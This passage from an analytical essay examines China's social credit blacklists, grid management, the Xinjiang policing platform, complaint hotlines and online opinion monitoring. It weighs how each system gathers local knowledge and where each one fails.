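There is much less evidence about mistaken identity. The published entries show only part of each identity number, so an employer or neighbour could confuse two people who have the same name. Stolen identity cards are probably a worse problem, because courts can also restrict the legal representative of a company that defaults. If a fraudster registers a company with a stolen card, the card's owner may not find out until she tries to buy a train ticket.

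Local governments made a different kind of error by punishing conduct that had little to do with trust, even when the records were accurate. Some cities announced that jaywalking, fare dodging or eating on the metro would go on people's credit records. Daum argues in *Untrustworthy* that China has fewer checks on such experiments because it lacks independent courts and free media that would draw attention to abuses.

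The automatic refusals also miss some of the debtors they are meant to stop. *Courts crack down on noncompliance with rulings* (Cao, 2026) describes a debtor named Gu who illegally bought plane and fast-train tickets and took 25 trips abroad. So the refusals may keep someone like Li, who thought the matter was settled, from getting home while a determined evader travels freely.

### Why joint punishment multiplies an error

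Under joint punishment, when one agency blacklists a person or company, many other agencies penalise them too. Xi Jinping's slogan for this, quoted in *The Social Credit System And China's Rule Of Law* (2019), was that those who breach trust should "not be able to move a single step". According to the Verfassungsblog essay, if the food and drug regulator blacklists a company for selling tainted food, this can affect the company's application to run a securities business.

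If 1 percent of the 2.34 million new listings in 2025 were wrong, and 20 agencies and companies copied each listing, the 23,400 errors would create 468,000 more false records.

Correcting the original would not correct all the copies. If each of the 20 organisations had a 95 percent chance of updating its copy within a week, and their delays were independent, the chance that all of them did so would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. Nearly two thirds of the people whose records the court had corrected would still have a problem somewhere. Even at 99 percent, about 18 percent would. (These rates are invented, since nobody publishes the real ones.)

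An agency can avoid stale copies by checking the court's own database each time it decides a case. But if the court's entry is wrong, every system that checks it will produce the same refusal. If several officials had decided independently, at least one might have noticed that the debtor had a receipt.

The people who operate those systems don't have the court file and have little reason to ask for it. A railway clerk can't sell Li a ticket when the booking system rejects his card. An official considering a licence application usually has more freedom, but like the officials who ran the health codes, she risks more by being lenient than by being strict.

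### Corrections since 2020

In December 2020 the State Council's General Office required agencies to base any new blacklist on a law, a regulation or a central policy document, and to match the punishment to the offence. National catalogues of permitted records and punishments followed a year later. A city could no longer create on its own a credit penalty for jaywalking, although local legislatures could still make some additions to the catalogues.

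The next set of changes made it easier to get off a list. The Credit Repair Measures, which the national planning agency issued in November 2025, took effect on 1 April 2026. United Daily News's *信用修復新規分析*, an article for Taiwanese companies, explains how they sort breaches:

| Breach | Examples | How long the record stays public |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Small fines, late annual reports | Usually not published, otherwise at most 3 months |
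| General | Larger fines, confiscation of illegal property | 3 months to 1 year |
| Serious | Revoked licences, very large fines | 1 to 3 years |

A company applies through one national website, which forwards the application to the agency that made the entry. The agency has three working days to say whether it accepts the application and seven more to decide it. This is a sensible answer to the problem of copied entries because it returns the decision to officials who have the file.

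When a firm clears a penalty that resulted from an inspection, Beijing's market regulator now removes both the penalty and the inspection result from the firm's public record, according to CCTV News's *企业失信怎么补救？* (2026). Previously, the inspection result stayed on the record. The regulator also removes some entries without an application, such as when a firm files a missing annual report.

It also changes the rules for bankrupt firms that are trying to restructure. Their bad records prevented them from completing the restructuring, but they could not have the records repaired until they completed it. A firm can now show a court ruling and have its records hidden while it carries out the plan. A competent official would have seen the contradiction in the old rules in her first such case, but she could do little about it without a written exception.

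Removal from the blacklist has become easier, but few serious tax offenders have been removed early. Liu Kaixiong (2026) reports in *今年已有1219户重大税收违法失信主体修复信用* that the tax authorities removed 12,028 entries in the first nine months of 2026, but only 1,219 of them early, after the offenders had paid 1.355 billion yuan in tax, late fees and fines. The authorities now tell offenders about credit repair when they blacklist them, instead of waiting for them to ask.

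Written exceptions also need a cut-off, which can be arbitrary. The central bank agreed to stop showing overdue loans of up to 10,000 yuan if borrowers repaid them by 31 March 2026. A loan officer could have distinguished someone who owed 10,500 yuan because of a long illness from a careless borrower who owed 9,500, but only the careless borrower could qualify for relief under the rule. Economic Daily's *信用修复没有方便之门* (2026) warns that fraudulent agents charged desperate borrowers to help them get round the limit, even though official credit repair is free.

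### What judges can now do

Judges have gained, or at least been told to use, more discretion than these exceptions give other officials. Guidance from the end of 2019 let courts give debtors one to three months before publishing their names. In its March 2026 work report, the Supreme People's Court says that courts do not list debtors who really have no assets, and that they give grace periods to those who are willing to pay and might be able to.

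Courts can also seize property but let the debtor keep using it. They did this for 120,600 companies in 2025, according to Gao. In Anhui, a court judged that a food supplier could recover, arranged a settlement and let it keep trading. The company paid its 9 million yuan debt on time. If the court had blacklisted the company instead, banks and customers might have abandoned it and the creditor might have got less.

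This discretion can be abused. One debtor pretended to need medical treatment so that a court would lift his spending restriction, and then went abroad to gamble. In 2025, the authorities punished 995 local court staff for abusing their powers over trials and enforcement.

Lack of time may limit judges more than the rules do. Courts received 6.18 million enforcement cases in the first half of 2026, 10 percent more than a year earlier, according to the Supreme People's Court's half-year figures. The work report doesn't include the number of debtors who received a grace period. A judge trying to find out whether the restaurant owner is hiding money may still have to rely on a database search alone.

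The central authorities limited blacklists in general seven years after publishing the defaulter list, and introduced the current repair rules more than five years after that. An official with the power to help Li could have done so in an afternoon, but only for him. The new rules apply to every company and agency they cover, even where there is no sympathetic official. But they address only problems that someone has already noticed and reported to Beijing. Most of the recent rules help businesses, whose blocked loans and contracts reduce the growth that officials want to report. A poor debtor who can't take a fast train to look for work is much less likely to get an exception.

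## Grid management: human informants on a digital platform

A Chinese judge who can't find a debtor in a database may be able to ask a neighbourhood worker who visits the debtor's home. *The grid management system in contemporary China* (Mittelstaedt, 2021) describes a case from February 2020, when staff of a court in Beiliu, in the southern region of Guangxi, were helping with epidemic work in local neighbourhoods. The workers there had lists of residents with addresses and phone numbers missing from the court's files, and helped the court deliver 31 summonses in person.

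Those workers belonged to a system called grid management. Local governments divide each district into grids, typically of 300 to 500 households, and assign each one to a grid worker. The worker walks the grid, records residents, hazards and disputes in an app, and either settles problems or refers them to superiors. An autocrat might hope to build a database this way while keeping workers who know the neighborhood.

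### From one Beijing district to the whole country

Beijing's Dongcheng district began the experiment in 2004. Inside Story reports that officials divided its 25 square kilometres into 1,652 units and gave a code to each of 168,339 public facilities, including toilets and street lamps. Mittelstaedt counts only 589 grids, probably because the district used larger cells for disputes and policing than for street lamps. Each of these grids had a team of seven that included a police officer and a firefighter. In 2007 the city of Zhoushan tried a gentler version, with service teams for every 100 to 150 families.

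The party leadership endorsed grid management in 2013, and in 2015 it told local governments to cover their urban areas by 2020. Official media claimed 93 percent coverage of urban and rural communities by the end of 2016. Pei, in *Grid Management* (2021), collects the figures that provinces reported around 2020:

| Province | Grids | Grid workers | Workers per grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhejiang | 61,000 | 330,000 | 5.4 |
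| Jiangsu | 120,000 | 300,000 | 2.5 |
| Shandong | 168,000 | 275,000 | 1.6 |
| Hebei | nearly 100,000 | 123,000 | 1.2 |
| Guangdong | 140,000 | over 170,000 | 1.2 |

Zhejiang is unlikely to need more than four times as many people per grid as Guangdong, so the provinces probably counted different things. Many of these workers are part-timers, volunteers or existing neighbourhood staff with a new title. In Dazhou, a city in Sichuan, only 3 percent were paid and full-time. Pei concludes that most grids were probably relabelled neighbourhood committees, and that only rich cities had made real progress.

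Grid workers are poorly paid. Those in Hebei reportedly took home 1,500 yuan a month, and a district in Fujian spent 36,000 yuan a year on each full-time worker in the mid-2010s, including benefits and equipment. Pei estimates that China would need 1.4 million full-time workers to have one for every 1,000 people. At 3,000 yuan a month, they would cost 50.4 billion yuan a year, about 4 percent of what local governments spend on public security. But the central government provided no dedicated funding, and poor counties can't easily find the money themselves.

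### A leaking ceiling

A hypothetical dispute shows how a case moves through the system. Water is leaking through Mrs Lin's ceiling, and her upstairs neighbour, Mr Zhao, shouts at anyone who knocks.

1. Mrs Lin stops the grid worker on her round. The worker photographs the stain and opens a case in the app under "neighbour dispute".
2. The worker knows that Zhao lost his job as a driver in the spring, and guesses that he is ashamed because he can't pay for a plumber. She fetches a retired foreman from the fifth floor, whom Zhao respects.
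3. With the foreman there, Zhao opens the door. The repair costs 600 yuan. Mrs Lin pays, and Zhao agrees to give her 100 yuan a month.
4. The worker uploads a photograph of the mended pipe and closes the case. If Zhao had refused, she could have sent it to the residents' community, which could have sent it on to the subdistrict. Staff at a command centre there can assign a case to the police or the housing office.

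A moisture sensor could have detected the leak but not found the foreman. The closed case contains only two photographs, an address and a date. The worker could have typed the rest into a remarks box, but she had no particular reason to. If she leaves next month, her replacement won't know about Zhao's job.

Platforms can also send cases to grid workers. By 2017 the city of Fuzhou had linked its grid workers' app to video surveillance, a public hotline and an emergency command system, according to Thornton. A command centre in Zhejiang displayed charts of the public mood, with problem areas flashing red.

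### What workers know about their neighbours

Officials wanted grids partly because they had lost local knowledge. According to Sixth Tone, they worried that migration was turning urban communities into a "society of strangers", where residents no longer knew each other well.

Recruiters for grid management tend to want locals. Of 88 job notices that Mittelstaedt collected from 2019 and 2020, 45 set conditions on where an applicant's household was registered, and 57 had political requirements. But local registration may show only that an applicant comes from the same city, not that they know who lives in a particular building. Workers learn who lives there by staying in the job, and Pei reports that turnover is high.

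A case from Nanjing shows what a grid worker can do with such knowledge. An elderly man, Mr Ji, told his grid worker that his mentally ill son might hurt the neighbours and that the family could hardly afford treatment. She checked the situation and brought in community leaders and legal specialists, and together they found a hospital that would take the son fairly cheaply. A camera would have revealed the danger only after the son hit someone. The story comes from local publicity, which favours successes, and it omits whether the son wanted to go.

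Grid workers also rely on other people's standing. *Grid Governance in China's Urban Middle-class Neighbourhoods* (Tang 2019), based on research in several cities between 2011 and 2016, found that the authorities settled neighbourhood conflicts partly by recruiting middle-class volunteers and using the influence of retired members of the urban elite. The invented foreman serves the same purpose. Workers need such allies because they have no power to give orders. They are contract staff, no national law defines their powers, and residents often resist when they try to enter a home.

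### Quotas and invented entries

The app changes what workers do with their time because their superiors can count what they enter. A township in Ningxia, a region in the north-west, set these minimums in 2019:

| Task | Minimum |
|---|---|
| Household visits | 10 a week |
| Incidents reported | 1 a week |
| Visits to drug users, petitioners and other surveillance targets | 1 a week |
| Visits to "key petitioners" | 1 a day |

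A worker with 300 households who did only the minimum would take 30 weeks to visit each once, but would see a key petitioner every day. She would also have to report an incident even in weeks when nothing happened. If every grid in Hebei had the same quota, the province would collect about 5 million incident reports a year, however few incidents occurred.

Some workers invent incidents to meet their quotas, and many more report trivial ones. Pei, citing a 2020 Chinese article on rural grids, says 90 percent of rural reports are trivial or useless. One useful report in ten would be quite good for a surveillance system, and far better than the one correct flag in a hundred in Anastasopoulos and Lian's example. But someone still has to read the useless reports, and the useful ones may concern problems such as potholes rather than security threats.

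The incentives also discourage workers from reporting serious trouble. Dongcheng's principle was that small conflicts should stay within the grid and ordinary disputes within the community. The Ningxia township penalised workers whose poor performance led to a collective petition or protest. A worker there has to report one incident a week, but reporting an angry crowd would invite questions about why she hadn't calmed it. The safest thing to report is a minor problem, such as a broken street lamp, that has already been fixed.

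Xu and He (2022), in *Can Grid Governance Fix the Party-state's Broken Windows?*, found a related problem after four months of observation in a southern Chinese city. The grid gave the state a strong means of gathering intelligence, but conflicting aims at different levels of government could prevent it from working. The study covers only one city, but the conflict is much like the one that led the propaganda department in Pan and Chen's study to withhold complaints.

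Scoring rules can make this better or worse. In Ziyan township, information and statistics made up 80 of a worker's 100 points, and residents' opinions of her made up only 10. In Shuangluo township, residents' opinions counted for 40. A worker in Ziyan who spent an afternoon calming Mr Zhao would probably have scored more by updating her lists instead.

### Beijing's campaign against fingertip formalism

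Chinese officials call work done for show "formalism", and they called its phone-based version "formalism at the fingertips", meaning compulsory check-ins, duplicate forms and photographs taken to prove that a visit happened. These photographs can show that a worker visited a home, but not that she listened to the residents. Shanghai's Jing'an district went further and gave its workers Bluetooth wristbands that recorded their patrols.

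The centre has been trying to reduce this burden for years. In July 2015 the Ministry of Civil Affairs issued a notice on cutting the workload of residents' committees, while the grid was adding to it. The party declared 2019 a year of relief for the grassroots. In December 2023 the central cyberspace authorities issued guidelines aimed specifically at fingertip formalism. The authorities discouraged points rankings, compulsory check-ins and judging work by screenshots or videos, and told agencies to merge or close apps that had little use. The general offices of the party and government issued broader rules in August 2024.

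It is hard to tell how much had changed by 2026. Governments can easily count the apps and chat groups they have closed, but a township that merges three apps into one may still demand all the same information. Closing an app also doesn't change the kind of rigid appraisal that Zhan and colleagues blamed for falsified data in Hubei. Beijing also relies on the same hierarchy to report whether it is asking for fewer reports, and officials could claim to have met that target without reducing their demands.

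### Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform

In Xinjiang, the north-western region that is home to the mostly Muslim Uyghurs, the state used a similar combination of people and software for mass detention. From 2017 the authorities held perhaps a million people in camps they called vocational training centres. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police system, combined data from checkpoints, cameras, phones and home visits, and flagged people for officials to investigate.

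Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the officials' app and published an analysis of its code in May 2019. Officials had to enter personal details as specific as height and blood type. The app listed 36 types of people for special attention, and the behaviour it treated as suspicious included rarely using the front door and not socialising with neighbours. Sensors could not easily record whether people socialised with their neighbours, so the state needed somebody to watch. Supervisors also used the app to assign tasks and score officials on completing them.

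If the system flagged a household for using too much electricity, an official had to visit, record an explanation such as new appliances or building work, and state whether the case still looked suspicious. In principle, he could clear the family. But a wrong clearance could end his career, while detaining a harmless person carried little risk for him. The same imbalance made officials too strict with health codes.

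In one week of June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in four southern prefectures as suspicious, according to police bulletins leaked to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists in 2019. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" and criminally detained another 706, together about 67 percent of those flagged. The rest had not necessarily been cleared, since officials may not have had time to find and question everyone within the week. Another bulletin concerned users of Zapya, a file-sharing app. Officials were to investigate them individually and send anyone they could not clear of suspicion for "concentrated training".

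In December 2020 Human Rights Watch described a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture whom the platform had flagged. Only about a tenth were listed for terrorism or extremism. One woman was listed for receiving four calls from a foreign number, which belonged to her sister. A neighbour could have explained the calls, but that would not have helped her, because having a relative abroad was itself a ground for suspicion.

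Some officials did release detainees. Wang Yongzhi, who ran Yarkand county, quietly released more than 7,000, according to leaked party documents that The New York Times reported on in November 2019. In a confession that he probably signed under duress, he wrote that the policy did not fit local conditions and that so many detentions would deepen resentment. He also worried about meeting his economic targets. The party removed and prosecuted him. In 2017 it opened more than 12,000 investigations of party members in Xinjiang over the "fight against separatism", over twenty times as many as the year before. After that, few officials would have wanted to tell the centre that its policy was causing resentment.

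Local knowledge did not make officials lenient. A spreadsheet from Karakax county, leaked in 2020, covered 311 detainees and included recommendations on whether to release them. It also contained local officials' notes on the prayers, dress and attitude of the detainees' relatives, which the officials could write only because they knew the families.

### Whether the state needs mediators or data collectors

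Local governments have mostly designed the grid worker's job as data collection. The city of Jianyang in Sichuan lists 135 tasks for full-time workers. Mittelstaedt classes 108 of them as finding hazards or gathering information, 18 as publicity and mobilisation, 8 as writing reports about disputes, and only one as persuading the people in a dispute. These counts don't measure time, and persuading people in a single dispute can take all week, but a worker with 135 duties will probably do the quick ones first.

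Sensors could take over some of these duties, such as checking street lamps and spotting smoke, but they may not be cheaper, at least in poor counties where a worker earns 1,500 yuan a month. The platforms had trouble with the information they already received. Mittelstaedt found that grid centres often got faulty or incomplete data, could not analyse it, or could not share it properly with other departments.

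Grid workers also take blame that might otherwise fall on the state. *Made in China Journal*'s *Grid Managers, the Moral Logic of Guan, and State–Society Dynamics in China* (2023) observes that during lockdowns people often thanked the party-state for good food deliveries but blamed grid workers when things went wrong. When health codes turned red in Shenzhen in October 2022, residents called their grid workers, who reportedly slept less than three hours that night. If a ruler replaced these workers with an app, the ruler would have fewer people to take the blame.

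The state still needs people on the ground for more than cheap data, but their role varies by place. In Xinjiang, it mainly needed people who would look inside homes and carry out detentions, and it punished those who used their own judgement to let people go. In an ordinary city, it needs someone who can persuade a resident like Mr Zhao to open his door. Grid workers have no legal power to make him, so they can often do this only because they know him. Most scoring rules hardly reward getting to know residents, and a worker who is behind on her ten household visits may photograph the ceiling and leave.

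## Complaint hotlines as a source of local knowledge

If a grid worker photographs Mrs Lin's ceiling and leaves, Mrs Lin can still ring 12345, the government hotline that most Chinese cities run. Her call goes to the city, so neither the grid worker nor the worker's boss can leave it out of a report. An autocrat who distrusts his officials has good reason to want such calls, because citizens will use them to report problems that his officials hide.

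### Why dictators want complaints

People who fear punishment pretend to support a dictator, so he can't tell how unpopular he is or how much he needs to concede. Political scientists call this the dictator's dilemma. In *Dictatorship and Information* (2023), Dimitrov used party and secret police archives to study how communist rulers, mainly in Bulgaria and China, tried to solve it. He distinguishes information the state extracts, mostly through surveillance, from information people volunteer, mostly in complaints.

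In an interview with the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, Dimitrov explained why complaints are easier to interpret. Someone who asks for housing or unpaid wages is not lying about being dissatisfied, whereas someone who suspects the police are listening may pretend to be loyal. (A complaint can still be wrong about the facts, for example if a caller exaggerates a neighbour's noise.)

Dimitrov found that complaints fell as the East European regimes approached collapse, although he had expected them to rise. Party insiders saw the fall as a loss of trust, because people who complain still expect the government to act. He concludes that complaints and protests move in opposite directions. Few calls to a hotline should therefore worry an autocrat, although they don't mean that he is about to lose power. In *Vertical Accountability in Communist Regimes* (2013), Dimitrov found that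 the complaint system eroded and loyalty declined in both Bulgaria and China before 1989, but the Chinese government survived by using force.

Accurate reports of public anger can help a ruler's rivals as well as the ruler. Bulgaria's leader, Todor Zhivkov, knew in the summer of 1989 about the popular unrest and a plot against him, but his colleagues still removed him in November. The economy was too weak to pay for concessions, and people had lost much of their fear. According to Matovski (2024), in a review of Dimitrov's book, the plotters dared to act only after reading security service reports on public discontent.

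### From a phone call to a ranking

Beijing opened a "Mayor's Hotline" in 1987 with one line and three operators. By 2024 its successor had more than 1,700 operators, according to the Beijing Municipal Government (2024). In January 2019 the city began a reform called "swift response to public complaints", which used the hotline to assess local officials. Suppose the bus station with the street vendors were in Beijing, and a shopkeeper called to say the carts were blocking her door.

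1. An operator records the complaint, puts it in a category and finds the office responsible. This takes 3.7 minutes on average, according to an opinion piece by two Beijing researchers for the state broadcaster CGTN (2026).
2. The hotline sends a work order to the subdistrict or to a department of the district government.
3. The office has a fixed time to deal with it. China Daily reported in 2019 that the city had cut the limit from 15 working days to seven days. A subdistrict can summon departments whose powers it lacks, under the slogan "the street whistles, the department reports".
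4. An operator rings the shopkeeper back to ask whether the problem is solved and whether she is satisfied. Officials said in 2019 that they would not close a case until the caller was.
5. The city works out response, resolution and satisfaction rates for all 343 subdistricts and townships and ranks them.

The hotline received 25.8 million requests in 2025, more than one for every resident. Operators answered 16.4 million directly and sent out the other 9.4 million as work orders. These figures come from the Beijing Municipal Administrative Service and Data Management Bureau's *北京12345市民服务热线2025年度数据分析报告* (2026), which puts the resolution rate at 97.3 percent and the satisfaction rate at 97.7 percent. When the reform began, the rates were 53 and 65 percent, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *'Swift Response to Public Complaints' promotes grassroots governance* (2024).

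Many of these requests contain little local knowledge. About 7.1 million concerned online platforms, such as ticket sellers that refused refunds. The bureau's district figures add up to about 1.08 million work orders for subdistricts and townships, or 4 percent of all requests. Requests rose 6.6 percent in 2025, which by Dimitrov's reasoning is a sign of trust, but a rise in refund disputes could easily hide a fall in complaints about the government.

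The city learns from the calls. Complaints about the metro jumped in May 2025, when security checks became stricter, and wage disputes peaked at 106,000 in January. Since 2021 the city has also chosen more than 70 recurring problems for special attention. It doesn't choose them by volume alone, since the 2025 list included rural water supply, which produced 10,473 work orders, as well as online shopping, which produced 487,926.

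The hotline prevents a subdistrict from hiding the shopkeeper's call from the city. But a city government that runs its own hotline could still hide embarrassing calls from the national leadership, much as the prefecture propaganda department did with online complaints.

### Who calls and who doesn't

The bureau's report breaks requests down by topic and district but not by the caller's age, income or origin. Taken alone, the district figures seem to show that rural people are under-represented. In 2025, Chaoyang, a large urban district, had about 400 work orders per 1,000 residents counted in the 2020 census, while Yanqing, a mountainous district on the city's edge, had about 190.

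But these figures assign each complaint to the district that has to act on it, which may not be where the caller lives. Complaints about traders and markets make up a high share of Chaoyang's cases, and many of the callers may live elsewhere. If we count only work orders sent to subdistricts and townships, the rates are closer, at about 50 per 1,000 residents in Chaoyang and 40 in Yanqing. The comparison is therefore only weak evidence that villagers complain less.

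Dimitrov found a much more serious gap among ethnic minorities. The Bulgarian and Chinese governments received few complaints from minorities and recruited few informants among them, so leaders knew least about these groups, which they feared more than any others. Both governments turned to repression and forced assimilation.

People whose livelihood is illegal also have reason to stay silent. The shopkeeper by the bus station has a lawful complaint, but the forty vendors can hardly call 12345 to ask the city to let them keep trading without licences. If the official clears the street, her score counts the resolved case and the satisfied caller but not the effect on the vendors. A hotline could therefore undermine forbearance even without camera surveillance.

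### How officials earn a good score

Some of the improvement since 2019 is probably real, because a subdistrict that must answer within days can't ignore people as easily. But officials' careers depend on the same numbers that the city cites as proof of success.

Zhao Jinxu and Meng Tianguang (2021) matched 1.725 million Beijing calls and 281,000 call-backs from 2018 with the careers of local leaders. Leaders' promotion incentives, measured by factors such as age and career path, affected how their governments responded. Subdistricts and townships tended to focus on procedure, such as contacting the caller promptly, while districts tended to focus on solving the problem. The calls were made the year before the citywide reform, so the study can't show whether the reform changed this.

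A ranking also makes each unhappy caller damaging to local officials. The average subdistrict or township received about 262 work orders a month in 2025. If it matched the city's satisfaction rate, about six of those orders would leave the caller dissatisfied. One resident who rang six times a month about something the subdistrict could not give him would double that number. An official might well find it easier to pay him than to argue, which would encourage his neighbours to ring more often.

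Some places demand high scores even for requests that the lowest-level officials cannot grant. Liu Zexing (2024) describes authorities in western China that rank townships every month on the same three rates. The top two share their experience with the others, while the authorities publicly name the bottom three and make them explain their low rankings.

Officials can improve satisfaction scores without improving services. *花式“讨好评”，难获“真满意”* (2023), a Chinese press report on government satisfaction surveys, describes text messages asking residents to answer "very satisfied". A household in one village had a sheet listing 11 survey questions and the answers to give. Elsewhere, a notice offered residents 100 to 300 yuan for recording themselves giving a good answer, and the authorities disciplined six officials over it. Officials could use these methods on a hotline's call-backs too, although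 the report doesn't show how often they do.

Scoring can also divert effort from problems that nobody has phoned in. People's Daily Online (2026) criticises assessments that measure whether an office handled each work order well but not whether the same problem became rarer. An office assessed this way can record three successes for pumping out the same cellar three times, but may get no credit for repairing a drain before it floods.

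Zhang Xiaojin, who heads a digital government institute at Tsinghua University, told Zheng Xinyu (2026) that hotlines nationally showed a tension between high "surface satisfaction" and a falling rate of direct handling. He urged cities to "squeeze out the water", a Chinese expression for removing inflated figures.

### Appeals about polluting factories

An experiment on factory pollution offers better evidence that complaints can change what officials do. China's environment ministry collects hourly emissions data from 24,620 major plants, which produce more than 75 percent of the country's industrial emissions. The data are public and regulators can see every violation as it happens, yet more than a third of the plants broke emissions standards in 2019.

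Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, randomly assigned the plants to different kinds of complaint or to none. For eight months they checked each day which plants had broken a standard the day before. When a plant in a treatment group had done so, citizen volunteers complained either privately to the regulator or the firm, or publicly on Weibo, a social media platform. The volunteers complained about nearly 3,000 violations.

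| | Change relative to plants with no complaints |
|---|---|
| Violations, private complaints | about −25% |
| Violations, public complaints | more than −60% |
| Sulphur dioxide concentration, public complaints | −12.2% |
| Chemical oxygen demand (a measure of water pollution), public complaints | −3.7% |

The private and public complaints had essentially the same wording, so the difference came from who could see them. In a further test, Buntaine and colleagues added ten "likes" and "shares" to some Weibo posts, which otherwise averaged fewer than one. This made regulators 40 percent more likely to reply and nearly 65 percent more likely to inspect the site.

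Regulators might have neglected other polluters to deal with these cases. To test this, the researchers assigned 95 percent of the plants to treatment in some cities and 70 percent in others. Plants without complaints did not pollute more in the cities with more complaints, and sulphur dioxide in the air was 3.5 percent lower there, though that result is only weakly significant.

The monitors had already reported every violation, so all regulators learned from the complaints was that somebody was angry and, if the complaint was public, that other people might join in. If an autocrat replaces local reports with sensors, his officials may ignore the readings until someone complains. A call to 12345 is more like the experiment's private complaints, which had less than half the effect of the public ones, although Beijing's ranking puts a kind of pressure on officials that the experiment did not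 test.

### What a category leaves out

According to Zhang, many Chinese cities already use software to dispatch hotline cases, make call-backs and recognise callers' emotions, and Beijing plans an AI agent for 12345. A language model can do much of an operator's paperwork. It can summarise the call transcript, choose a category from the city's list, suggest which office should act and draft a reply for a person to check. It is also much less likely than older keyword-based software to send a complaint about "water" to the water company when the caller means a leaking roof.

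Even a correct category can leave out the most important part of a call. Suppose the shopkeeper mentions that an inspector seized a cart on Tuesday and that two of the vendors' brothers have been shouting outside his office ever since. The model correctly files her call under street trading and adds it to the monthly total. The warning remains in the transcript, where a model could find it if someone had told it to look for signs of a fight. Dimitrov similarly argues that raw intelligence data become useful only when someone brings a question to them and an analyst interprets the result. Zhang warns that inconsistent categories and missing labels distort what cities conclude from their data.

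An earlier attempt to record callers' moods used crude categories. Sixth Tone's *Chinese City Records, Analyzes Citizens’ Emotions* describes a hotline that classed 81,124 callers as "mild", 5,864 as "gloomy", 4,885 as "irritated" and 541 as "out of control". A supervisor took the large number of mild callers as a sign that residents were satisfied with the hotline, but people can also be polite on the phone because they want help or are afraid.

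Some callers may also withhold the information the government most wants. Sixth Tone reports that one city's hotline has a special team for calls related to stability maintenance. If residents come to believe that mentioning a planned protest will lead to a police visit, they will probably report the grievance behind it, such as unpaid wages, without mentioning the protest.

### Settling the case

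Even when a hotline call is classified perfectly, someone still has to go and look into it. Wu Chunlai (2023), who studied the hotline in villages, found that the technology had difficulty sorting requests accurately or checking whether they were true, so cadres had to deal with many of them in person. They met simple requests directly, took vague ones through a procedure, and tried to talk people out of improper ones. To dissuade a caller, a cadre has to know whether that person is greedy, desperate or feuding with a relative.

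Pinggu, a largely rural district of Beijing, refers some complaints to the residents themselves. Chen Feng (2024) describes how people who know one another discuss and judge a complaint, and considers this a step from responding to complaints towards self-government. Neighbours can often tell at once that a claim is false, which neither an operator nor a model could do from the call alone. But they may also side with the more popular party. For example, forty unlicensed vendors might do worse at a meeting full of shopkeepers than they did with the official who let them trade until nine.

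## Online opinion monitoring as early warning

Street vendors who operate illegally can hardly complain to a government hotline, but one of them might post a video when an inspector seizes her cart. Chinese officials use software and staff to find such posts before a crowd forms. If the monitoring works, a ruler could learn about local anger without depending on the official who caused it or on a citizen willing to file a complaint.

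### How a post reaches an official

Commercial firms collect what people publish on Weibo (a platform similar to Twitter), the messaging app WeChat and the review site Douban, and curate it for clients, according to AI Now Institute's *(Un)Seeing China through Platform Trace Data*. People's Daily, the party's newspaper, runs its own monitoring agency. Qin, Strömberg and Wu (2017), in *Why Does China Allow Freer Social Media?*, report that government agencies across the country had invested heavily in monitoring systems. Some offices also do the monitoring themselves, like the propaganda department that Pan and Chen studied.

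Suppose the vendor posts her video at noon. In a simplified system, it would go through four steps.

1. **Collection.** A program downloads the post. The company that supplied Qin and colleagues' data downloaded posts by the most-followed users at least daily, but posts by the least-followed only once a week. A vendor with thirty followers could therefore go unnoticed for days, unless the platform gives the government faster access.
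2. **Scoring.** Software looks for keywords such as "beating", or a model estimates how sensitive the post is.
3. **Reading.** A person reads the posts with high scores and decides which ones matter.
4. **Escalation.** The reader puts the video in a report for the client, who decides whether to tell anyone higher up.

If the monitoring client is the county whose inspector took the cart, the central government may learn no more than it did before. The department Pan and Chen studied saw the online complaints but withheld more than half of them from officials above the prefecture. To bypass local officials, the central government has to do its own monitoring.

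Language models have mostly changed the second and third steps. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a study for an Australian think tank, found that AI now does much of online censorship, which depends on the same ability to recognise sensitive posts. Large technology companies sell censorship tools to smaller ones. But more than 100 job advertisements for content reviewers suggest that companies still need people for cultural and political judgement. Ryan and colleagues expect companies to need fewer reviewers as the technology improves.

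The state is also paying for models that can monitor opinion in Uyghur, Tibetan, Mongolian and Korean, because most commercial models handle these languages poorly. Dimitrov found that communist governments received few complaints from minorities, so these models could provide information that complaints do not, as long as people still write what they think.

Language models may not make monitoring cheaper overall. In an interview in Truex's *Will AI Create Permanent Dictatorships?*, Jennifer Pan pointed out that the models also produce far more text for a government to sort through.

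### Weibo posts before strikes and protests

The best evidence that monitoring can work comes from the 13.2 billion Weibo posts from 2009 to 2013 that Qin and colleagues analysed, which they estimate is about 95 percent of everything published there. They took a list of 545 large strikes, protests and clashes from the broadcaster Radio Free Asia, and counted how many posts with related keywords came from the same prefecture:

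| Event | Posts on a day without one | Posts the day before | Posts on the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | 2.5 | 48.1 | 167.3 |
| Protest | 4.4 | 54.3 | 62.6 |
| Clash with the authorities | 0.7 | 3.4 | 6.1 |
| Anti-Japan demonstration | 4.5 | 924.6 | 2,036.6 |
| Coal mine accident | 1.2 | 0.7 | 3.0 |

They included mine accidents as a check. Nobody can discuss an accident before it happens, so a rise in discussion the day before would have suggested that the dates were wrong. Newspaper coverage didn't predict the protests and strikes.

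They then tried a very crude alarm, which went off whenever anyone in a prefecture used one of the keywords. Over three years and 316 prefectures, it gave a day's warning of 115 out of 130 strikes and 42 out of 43 anti-Japan demonstrations. But the strike alarm went off on 104,241 of 346,020 prefecture-days, or 30 percent of them, and an alarm that went off equally often at random would have caught about 39 strikes. Only about one alarm in 900 came before a strike on the list. (The true share was higher, because the list was incomplete.)

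Qin and colleagues suggest having people read the posts behind each alarm. They read the strike posts from the 100 busiest prefecture-days in about two hours and found 23 strikes that were on their list and 14 that were not. At that speed, checking every strike alarm would take 2,080 hours, roughly one person's working year.

This is probably too optimistic, because the busiest days are likely to be those when a strike has already started. In a random sample of 1,000 posts containing strike keywords, 178 described a strike in progress and only 5 described one still to come. Someone reading the posts the day before a strike would often have seen that people were unusually agitated, but not that they would stop work the next day.

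The alarm was tested only on strikes and anti-Japan demonstrations, because censors were less likely to delete posts about them. A ruler probably worries more about protests against the government.

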